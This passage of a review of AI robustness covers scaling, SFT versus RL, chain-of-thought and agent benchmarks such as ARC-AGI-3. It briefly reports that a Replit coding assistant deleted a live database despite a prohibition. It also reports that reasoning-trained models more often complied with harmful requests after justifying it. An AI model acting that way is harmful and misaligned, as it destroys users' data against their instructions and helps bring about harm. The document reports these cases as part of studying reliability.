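where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on those data could reach. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated these two limits from how loss fell with computing power, then fitted K and κ to the checkpoints.

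For example, suppose E_text is 2, E_test is 2.5, K is 1.5 and κ is 1.2. A checkpoint with a loss of 3 on general text then has a predicted test loss of 4. More training might lower its loss on general text to 2.5, which would move it along the curve to a predicted test loss of about 3.15. If different pretraining data raised K to 2.2, the curve itself would change, and a model with a loss of 3 on general text would have a predicted test loss of 4.7.

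Loss has a practical advantage over accuracy because it can improve before a model starts getting answers right. One model never scored above chance on a set of hard science questions, but the formula still described its loss on them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, at about 420 million parameters each. Llama is a transformer and Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running internal state. They added models published by other groups, bringing the total to more than 6,000 checkpoints, and compared models that differed in only one respect.

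| What changed | Versions compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and versions of The Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Several common tokenizers | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT and Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimisation settings | Learning rate, schedule and weight decay | Negligible |

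The choice of dataset made a clear difference after about 8 billion tokens of training. Llama had an average test loss of 4.68 and Mamba 4.70 when pretrained on an uncopyrighted version of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. With FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, Llama's loss was 4.04 and Mamba's was 3.88.

No pretraining dataset was best on every test. On MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, Mamba had a loss of 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.04 after training on C4, a more general web collection. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, C4 gave the lower loss, 3.73 compared with 3.94. A provider that changes its data mix could therefore help one application and hurt another.

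Architecture also had some effect. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Llama and Mamba both had a loss of 2.90 on similar text, but on a set of easier science questions, Llama's loss was 5.73 and Mamba's was 5.27. The gap was smaller when they were trained on the other datasets.

These results suggest that scale mostly moves a model along its curve, lowering error on general text and on the tests together, while changing the data can move it to a different curve. The results don't establish whether the shift to a different curve comes from coverage or from better features. For example, FineWeb-Edu probably contains many pages that resemble MMLU questions, so its advantage on MMLU would come largely from coverage.

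The study is also limited as evidence about robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched pairs of ID and OOD tests, so they compared general text with ordinary benchmarks. They trained small models and measured the effects of pretraining, but not of the post-training that commercial models also receive.

There is broader evidence that scale improves many abilities together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analysed about 100 public models and found that a few underlying capabilities were enough to describe their performance. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into those capabilities. This fits the idea that scale lowers error everywhere, except that a model can be stronger in one capability than in another.

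### Replies and successors in 2026

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) built on the result in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where they call it perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They assume, without testing it, that two models with the same loss have the same capabilities if both used the same pretraining data. Their study therefore suggests that the idea has been influential, but it is not a replication. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. This is compatible with the correspondence, because models with equal losses could perform alike on a task even if nobody could have predicted their performance from their size.

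*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers indirect evidence that data is important. Models with different architectures and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) had training-loss curves of nearly the same shape when they received the same text in the same order. From one step to the next, the difference in difficulty between successive batches of text changed the loss about 50 times as much as updating the model did. The models had not yet trained on the batches being compared, so the similar curves mean that the loss of very different models rose or fell by nearly the same amount on the same unseen text. However, all of that text came from the training stream, so the result may not extend to OOD inputs.

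*Nexus* (2026) is the main challenge to the view that pretraining data and loss determine downstream performance. It reports that changing the optimiser improved results on downstream tasks while pretraining loss stayed nearly the same. The experiments used models with 130 million to 2.3 billion parameters and kept the other training settings the same. If the result holds up, two models trained on the same data to the same loss can still perform differently.

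*Nexus* contradicts *LLMs on the Line* less than it seems to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had planned to compare two optimisers, but left one out because models trained with it generally failed to converge. Their finding about optimisation therefore covers settings such as the learning rate, not the choice of optimiser. They also said that a new optimisation method might change the curves, and cited earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training had done so.

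Specialised data may be another exception. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that pretraining loss fell steadily as models and datasets grew, but in some settings the loss did not predict results on later tasks. This result from chemical data may not apply to customer messages, but it is a reason not to assume that a lower loss will help with an unusual task.

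There is fairly strong evidence that pretraining data have a large effect on which tests a model does well on. The evidence that almost nothing else matters is weaker and covers only common training methods.

### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Pretraining may not fix some failures in a model that is later fine-tuned. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In an out-of-support shift, some inputs could not reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution. In an in-support shift, every input could have come from it, but the mix of inputs has changed.

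If the retailer fine-tunes a model on English messages, a Portuguese complaint is out-of-support. If it collected those messages in January, when nearly everyone who mentioned a gift wanted a refund, the model might learn that "gift" means a refund request. In June, more customers write about late gifts. Such a message could have appeared in January, so the shift is in-support, but the model may still sort it wrongly.

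Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, to explain why pretraining might help only in the first case. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the features of the training examples. If the Portuguese word "reembolso" (refund) never appears in those examples, its feature is always zero and its weight never changes. Suppose pretraining gave the word a weight of 2.0, while a classifier with random starting weights gave it −0.5. Fine-tuning both classifiers on the same English messages brings them to the same weights for English words but leaves their weights for "reembolso" unchanged, so only the pretrained classifier will treat the word as a sign of a refund request.

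In general, the final weights are

ŵ = w*_ref + proj(w_init).

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies at right angles to all the fine-tuning examples, so training doesn't change it. Pretraining can therefore affect how the classifier behaves on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, but not on inputs like it. The proof assumes a suitable learning rate and training until the loss reaches its minimum. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof gives a reason to expect the same pattern in them but doesn't establish it.

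Experiments on image models showed much the same pattern. In one in-support test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted the training images with a colour linked to the right answer, then broke the link in the test images. In an out-of-support test, they tinted only the test images. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness in the first test but a substantial amount in the second. Changing how often each category appeared gave the same result as the first test, and turning images upside down gave the same result as the second.

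They also divided existing shifted datasets by whether each image could pass for an ImageNet photograph. Among sketches and other renditions, pretraining helped much more with the images that could not pass. This held after they adjusted for how hard the images were, though they classed only 162 of about 50,900 sketches as able to pass. On ImageNetV2, none of 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness. The largest had a billion parameters and had been pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

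Better fine-tuning data can fix some of the failures that remain after pretraining. In a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women were blond but only 2% of the men, and models trained on it often failed to recognise blond men. Starting from a pretrained model barely helped. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a small dataset that paired each photograph with a copy edited to change the person's hair colour. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on 64 of these images, all of women, made it accurate and much more robust. Models without pretraining needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

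The retailer could do something similar by writing pairs of gift messages that differ only in whether the customer wants a refund or reports a late parcel. If it only fine-tunes each new model on the January messages, the mistake about gifts may return after every upgrade.

The limit may be less strict for language models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work in which pretrained language models learned more from the few training examples that broke a misleading pattern. A few January messages about late gifts might therefore help. An application that uses a model without fine-tuning it avoids bias from fine-tuning data, though not from pretraining. In one image experiment, a pretrained model remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset that had no tennis-ball category, while a model trained only on that dataset was not sensitive to them.

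### Whether coverage counts as robustness

One could object that none of the gains from coverage are robustness. If the provider adds Portuguese complaints to the pretraining data, those complaints become in-distribution, and the model has only learned to handle a kind of input it has already seen.

The complaints are in distribution relative to the pretraining data, but they are still OOD relative to the application's English test cases, and customers benefit either way. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also point out that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data. It would therefore be odd to count a gain only when there was no overlap.

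However, the objection matters for predicting what will happen next. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared ways of making models less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Training on many prompt templates worked well when the tests used the same templates with new examples, but the paper attributes most of this advantage to template coverage and describes new tasks and templates as a harder and more informative test. Similarly, success with Portuguese complaints is weak evidence that the assistant can handle Hungarian ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise argues that a model can look robust on a benchmark because the test resembles its pretraining data, but fail when the user's goals or way of interacting with the model change.

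Wider coverage can also make a model worse on typical inputs. Language models are usually trained on text in which a given word is split into tokens the same way each time. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) pretrained a very small model on varied splits of the same text. The model became much better at predicting text with unusual splits but slightly worse with the usual ones. A larger model might not have the same trade-off.

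Builders can usefully ask whether an expected shift is likely to appear in the text that providers collect. That text will probably include new slang, well-known products and widely spoken languages, but probably not the retailer's own voucher codes.

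## What post-training and step-by-step reasoning contribute

After pretraining, providers train a model further, mostly with two post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Since 2025, a popular view has been that RL makes models robust while SFT makes them memorise. Other researchers have reproduced SFT's failures in the main experiment behind that view, but their work suggests that much of the difference between the two methods came from the training data.

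### How each method changes a model

An SFT example is a prompt with a finished answer. As in pretraining, the loss on each token of the answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Training raises the probability of these tokens, including those that only reflect the writer's style. Unlikely tokens have the most influence because the slope of −ln p is −1/p, so the same small rise in probability lowers the loss 50 times as much for a token at 0.01 as for one at 0.5. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace SFT's weaker generalisation to a similar problem in its updates. They multiply each token's loss by its probability and report better results than standard SFT on mathematics and code.

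RL needs a way to score answers instead of finished examples. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program checks each one. An answer with score r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If one answer in four is right (score 1) and the others are wrong (score 0), the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so RL works only where the model already succeeds sometimes.

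Learning from its own answers may also change a model less. Suppose the retailer's model answers a question about a late parcel with a chatty correct reply 40% of the time, a terse correct reply 10% of the time and a wrong reply 50% of the time. RL could remove the wrong replies and keep the other two in proportion, giving 80% chatty and 20% terse. If the retailer's SFT examples were all terse, SFT would push the model towards 100% terse. Both models would always be right, but the second would be much further from the original. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance:

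KL(q‖p) = Σ q · ln(q/p),

where p is a reply's old probability and q its new one. The result is 0.69 for the first model and 2.30 for the second.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting where answers are scored right or wrong, RL converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. SFT has no such bias and fits its training examples, even if that moves the model far from where it started.

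### Forgetting earlier skills

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a smaller change to a model preserves its other abilities. They used RL and SFT to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill while the benchmark scores stayed almost level. SFT reached similar results on the new skill but lowered those scores, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

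To find the cause, they took a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of labels were equally correct. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in its weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

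Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would change the small network least and used them for SFT. The network forgot less than it did under RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL. Both results suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the training method. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, which ruled out the explanation that RL causes less forgetting because it also trains on wrong answers.

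*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers. It finds that SFT can cause much less forgetting if the model writes fresh examples at each pass through the data, but that examples written only by the starting model are not enough. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that staying close to the old model on the new task protects an earlier task only if the two tasks' data are similar. For example, a model trained on refund messages could change very little on those messages and still change a lot on legal questions.

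Forgetting is a loss of skill on tasks the model could already do. Whether RL also helps with unfamiliar inputs is a separate question.

### Rules that the model was not trained on

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL on two tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new values. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Here the training rule is the reference distribution, and the changed rule is OOD.

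Each task had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also changed the city or the colour of the cards. All runs started from the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already undergone some SFT, and the two methods then used equal computing power.

| Shifted test | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
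| Card game, images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The scores for new directions are the share of individual steps that were right. RL improved every OOD result and SFT worsened every one, but the size of the effects varied widely. RL gained only about three points on new card values, while SFT almost eliminated the model's ability to navigate with new directions.

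RL failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, because the model's rambling answers were impossible to score. It also could not restore OOD performance after too much SFT. RL's OOD gain depended on how many times the model could check and revise its answer. In the text card game, RL added 6.0 points OOD with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one.

### Whether the method or the data makes the difference

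Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reran the card game and suggested that SFT failed because every training prompt gave the same card values, so the model could ignore that part of the prompt. They tested this by telling the model that face cards counted as 5. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68% when its answers were graded as if face cards still counted as 10, and 0% under the rule in the prompt.

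They then varied the card values during training. They also tried replacing bare answers with worked solutions, which show the reasoning before the answer. The table gives the Llama model's success rates.

| Training | Original game | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT, answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
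| SFT, worked solutions | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT, worked solutions, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Varying the rules in the prompts mostly fixed the problem when face cards were worth 5, but barely helped when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' experiment. Those values also require arithmetic with larger numbers, which only the models that wrote out their reasoning could do. Unvarying prompts therefore explain only part of the original result.

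The comparison somewhat favors SFT. The worked solutions used for SFT came from another model that Lin, Sang and colleagues had first trained on the same game with RL. They also chose which checkpoints to report by average score on these tests, which could inflate the results of any of the methods. In their second task, a box-pushing puzzle, the Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of puzzles of the original kind, so it was a weak baseline.

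The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RL used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, whereas SFT normally uses one correct answer. RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem did worse. SFT came close to RL when it used about 39,000 correct answers, the same number as RL had used. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts to the SFT data made the results comparable, perhaps because a wrong solution can still contain useful steps.

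The best SFT mixture did better than RL, but 90% of that mixture came from the RL-trained model and only 10% from a stronger model. These experiments show that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but not that a provider could have done without RL.

Some of the apparent gap may also come from answer formats. In the first comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, after SFT on the stronger model's answers alone. Guessing would score higher, so the model probably gave many answers in a format that neither the grading software nor a product's parser could read.

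Testing a model too early in training can also make supervised fine-tuning (SFT) look less general than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the models were much better at mathematics but little better, or worse, at other tasks. With more passes, most of the other scores rose above their starting level. For the same number of training steps, training on 2,500 examples eight times led to a score of 59.9% on a hard science test, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 examples once.

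*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) takes a similar view of models that handle images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. RL still has a practical advantage because it supplies the model with many varied answers close to its own. But a provider's announcement that it used more RL is weak evidence about how a new model will handle the retailer's unfamiliar messages.

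### Reasoning in familiar steps

Worked solutions were what made the difference on the harder card games. Writing intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, could help because an unfamiliar problem may consist of familiar parts. Suppose a customer paid for a £90 order with a £30 voucher and £60 from a card, and now returns a £45 item. The assistant may never have seen this combination, but it can work through it:

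1. The item is half the order.
2. Half the voucher is £15.
3. Half the card payment is £30.
4. The customer gets £15 back as a voucher and £30 on the card.

When a model reasons step by step, each line it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it only has to take one ordinary step at a time. It still has to choose the right steps, and errors accumulate. If each of four steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole solution has only about an 81% chance of being right.

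Ren and colleagues tested the value of the reasoning by removing it from their examples, leaving only a short solution and the answer. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on the full examples raised its score from 44.1% to 63.3% on the science test and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test. Training it on the shortened examples raised the scores to only 48.3% and 40.3%.

They also trained the same model on worked solutions to a number game much like Chu's card game. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its scores rose by about six points in coding and nine in science. The game contains no science, so the model must have learned something more general. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Smaller models often wrote solutions of similar length without the same gains.

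Reasoning examples also had drawbacks. The 14-billion-parameter model followed instructions better when it was trained on examples without the reasoning (71.7% compared with 68.9%). Training on reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after generating reasoning that justified doing so. A retailer using such a model might get correct refund calculations but have less control over what the assistant will discuss.

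### What small models trained from scratch can show

Zhao, Tan and colleagues argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that step-by-step reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. To control those data completely, they trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moved every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and another moved the first letter to the end. Applying both to APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN.

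They tested three kinds of shift:

- **Task:** Models solved 100% of problems with familiar pairs of operations. On a new pair of familiar operations, they solved 0.01%.
- **Length:** Models trained on four-letter strings solved every new four-letter problem but none with three or five letters.
- **Format:** Accuracy fell as Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced more tokens in the question.

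The written steps were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. In one test of a new pair of operations, every intermediate step was correct but almost every final answer was wrong. In another, the model had learned the two operations in one order and had to apply them in reverse. All its steps were wrong, but all its answers were right because the order doesn't affect the result.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem, which limits the error on shifted data:

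test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling term.

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If every test problem uses a pair of operations absent from training, Δ is 1 and the limit is above the largest possible loss, so the theorem is consistent with any result from a perfect score to total failure.

The experiments show that a model can write fluent steps and get a perfect in-distribution score without having learned the underlying rule. They are much weaker evidence about large models. A small model that has seen only a few pairs of operations can fit its training data equally well by learning "apply each operation in turn" or by copying patterns, and nothing in the data favours the general rule. Increasing the model's size to 3 billion parameters didn't help, but the larger models were trained on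 the same narrow data, whereas a commercial model has seen far more combinations of far more operations.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter problems. Both solved every two-step problem of the familiar kind, but no one-step problems and almost no three-step ones. Changing 5% of the input cut their accuracy from 100% to 32% and 10%, respectively. These failures resemble the card-game result, where narrow SFT with unvarying prompts taught a model to ignore its instructions. They may reflect that kind of fine-tuning more than how the two models reason without it. The number-game experiment by Ren and colleagues, which used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, shows that reasoning learned on a toy problem can transfer widely.

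In the letter experiments, a tiny share of examples of the new operations, about 0.00015, was also enough for the model to learn them quickly. A provider that includes a few examples of many kinds of problem may therefore get much of the benefit of covering them well.

### Altered mathematics tests

Math problems are useful for testing large models on variations of problems they have probably seen, because a tester can change a published problem and calculate the new answer. GSM-Symbolic (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. According to *ReverseMath* (2026), GSM-Symbolic turned the problems into templates with replaceable numbers and wording. For MATH-Perturb (2025), people rewrote harder problems by hand. *ReverseMath* itself inverts problems, which changes both the numbers and what the model has to work out. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) instead changes how the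 problem is presented.

A lower score on the altered version has at least three possible explanations: the model memorised the original answer, the new problem is harder, or the model is sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. The card game makes these explanations unusually easy to tell apart, because the same models played the original and altered versions.

When face cards became worth 5, the Llama model trained on bare answers fell from 71% to 0%, but 68% of its answers were correct under the old rule, which it had memorised. After training with varied rules, it scored 64% with that change but only 4% with numbers from 14 to 19, so most of the remaining failure came from harder arithmetic. With worked solutions instead of bare answers, it scored 91% and 80% on those two tests, but only 18% with five cards, which allow many more combinations. Averaging the scores on the altered tests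 would have hidden these differences.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a similar check for published word problems. It changes one number in a problem and tests whether the model still gives the old answer, which would suggest memorisation. It also paraphrases the problem while keeping the mathematics the same, so a model that fails the paraphrase is sensitive to wording.

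A change in difficulty is harder to rule out because, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* points out, new numbers also change a problem's mathematical constraints. For example, splitting £90 among three customers is easier than splitting £97 among seven, though both questions use the same template.

The choice of starting problems can also exaggerate the fall. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) alters problems that the tested model, or another model used to select them, had solved. If a model solves each problem nine times in ten, it will fail about a tenth of them on a second attempt even if nobody changes them. The multilingual study selects problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A problem that the model solves only one time in five has an 89% chance of being selected, so the model's 20% accuracy on a single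 later attempt would look like a steep fall.

The retailer's builder can avoid this by rerunning the original cases alongside the altered ones. For refund calculations, the builder could change the prices while keeping the arithmetic equally easy, reword the message without changing the prices, and separately add a second voucher to make the problem harder. Running all these cases on the old and new models would show which kind of failure the upgrade reduced.

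## Whether newer models are more robust

Providers disclose too little about training for a builder to predict how a new model will handle unfamiliar inputs. Giving successive models the same shifted test is more informative. Two such comparisons in 2026 seemed to conflict. In one, reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases on tests that included broken tools and reworded instructions. In the other, the best score on a set of unfamiliar games rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in about six months.

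### Fifteen models and three kinds of change

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026. Each model ran as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools instead of giving a single answer.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds while a second program plays the customer. An airline task counts as solved only if the database ends up in the right state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

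The ordinary tasks are the reference distribution here. The study changed them in three ways:

- Tool faults: each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Changed environment: the tools returned the same information in a different format. A departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", for example, and the label "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
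- Reworded instructions: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

For each kind of change, the robustness score is

R = min(accuracy after the change / ordinary accuracy, 1).

This score is the ratio of a model's accuracy on shifted data to its accuracy on ordinary data, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the ratio is 1.05 and the model scores 1.

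Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench for robustness to tool faults and changed environments, and scored high on GAIA too. Their robustness to reworded instructions varied much more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage in τ-bench's airline booking system because only a few sequences of actions make sense there. In GAIA's open-web tasks, a misreading can send the agent on a different search, and every later step builds on the mistake.

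Rewording matters for prohibitions as well as requests. In 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests with reworded instructions would have revealed whether the assistant would obey the prohibition. Their claim is plausible, but they made it after the event and did not test the assistant.

### Why two of the scores are near the ceiling

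The models scored high on tool faults largely because of how the test worked. According to the published procedure, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the model. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. Only 20% of calls trigger a fault, so the model receives an error on about 2.1% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of receiving at least one error, and it may be able to call the tool again. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well the retailer's assistant would work if the parcel lookup failed for an afternoon.

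The environment changes were also mild. Both label styles are common in public code, so they were probably familiar from pretraining. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they left out larger disruptions, such as reorganised databases and new API versions.

On GAIA, some of the environment changes also altered the question's wording. In one example, the software changed a question to lower case, rewrote the date and added "Please" and "Thank you". Scores stayed high under the environment changes, so mechanical edits like these seem to do little harm. The losses from rewording may come from the freer changes GPT-4o made.

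Some of those changes may have altered the task itself. One GAIA example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to work out which city is meant. Rewording could also make a task harder, such as by dropping a detail about how to format the answer, because GAIA accepts only answers that match the expected one almost exactly. As with altered mathematics problems, a lower score may reflect a harder task rather than sensitivity to wording.

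### What a clamped ratio leaves out

Clamping the score at 1 hides any improvement. If rewording made half of a model's tasks easier and raised its accuracy, the score would be the same as if the rewording had made no difference.

Capping the score at 1 also makes chance variation look like a lack of robustness. Suppose rewording has no real effect on a model that is right 80% of the time, but luck makes one measured accuracy 77% and the other 83%. The score is 0.93 if the reworded test gives the lower figure, and 1 instead of 1.08 if it gives the higher one. These average 0.96, so a perfectly robust model appears to lose 4% of its accuracy. More runs and more tasks reduce this error, but there are only 26 airline tasks, so each changes the accuracy by 3.8 percentage points in a single run.

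The score is also a ratio of averages, so it doesn't show how good the model is or which tasks it gets wrong.

The study's main finding, that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, is based on an even broader average. The overall score gives equal weight to robustness, consistency across repeated runs, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Robustness is itself the average of the three tests. If a model scored 0.98 for both tool faults and changed environments, raising its rewording score from 0.80 to 0.90 would halve the loss from rewording but raise the overall score by only about 0.01.

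The consistency component can even fall as a model improves. For a task that an agent solves with probability p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², so a task that the old model always fails scores a perfect 1. If the new model solves that task half the time, the score drops to 0.

Rabanser and colleagues report a general lack of progress, but they list robustness on GAIA among the exceptions. They also report that the latest leading models were generally a little more robust to rewording. Their results therefore show some improvement in robustness over two years of releases.

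### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that, at launch, people with no prior knowledge had solved every game, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

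The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it is

min((human actions / model actions)², 1),

where the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 100 gets 1%, one that needs 50 gets 4% and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score, up to the maximum, so part of a steep rise can come from models solving the same levels with less trial and error.

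Later models improved very quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports later scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

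All of these scores come from the standard scaffold, which ARC Prize uses to compare providers on equal terms. Some models also have a score with their provider's own context management, software that controls what information from earlier in the game stays in the model's input.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
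| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. This helps explain why scores rose so steeply, since working out the rules can raise a model's credit for a level from almost none to almost full. ARC Prize had expected that models which solved a game would still need far more exploration than people.

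Not all new models do well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model tested in October 2026, at 2.8%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use static puzzles, but 2.6% on the games in November. Developers who upgrade to a cheap new model cannot assume that it shares the gains of the most expensive ones.

### How much of the gain came from the scaffold

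On the standard scaffold, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With these features, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the run cost less.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that retained the reasoning and turned on compaction. The model scored 38.3% with these settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI reported only a tripling, so the two figures probably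 come from different sets of games.

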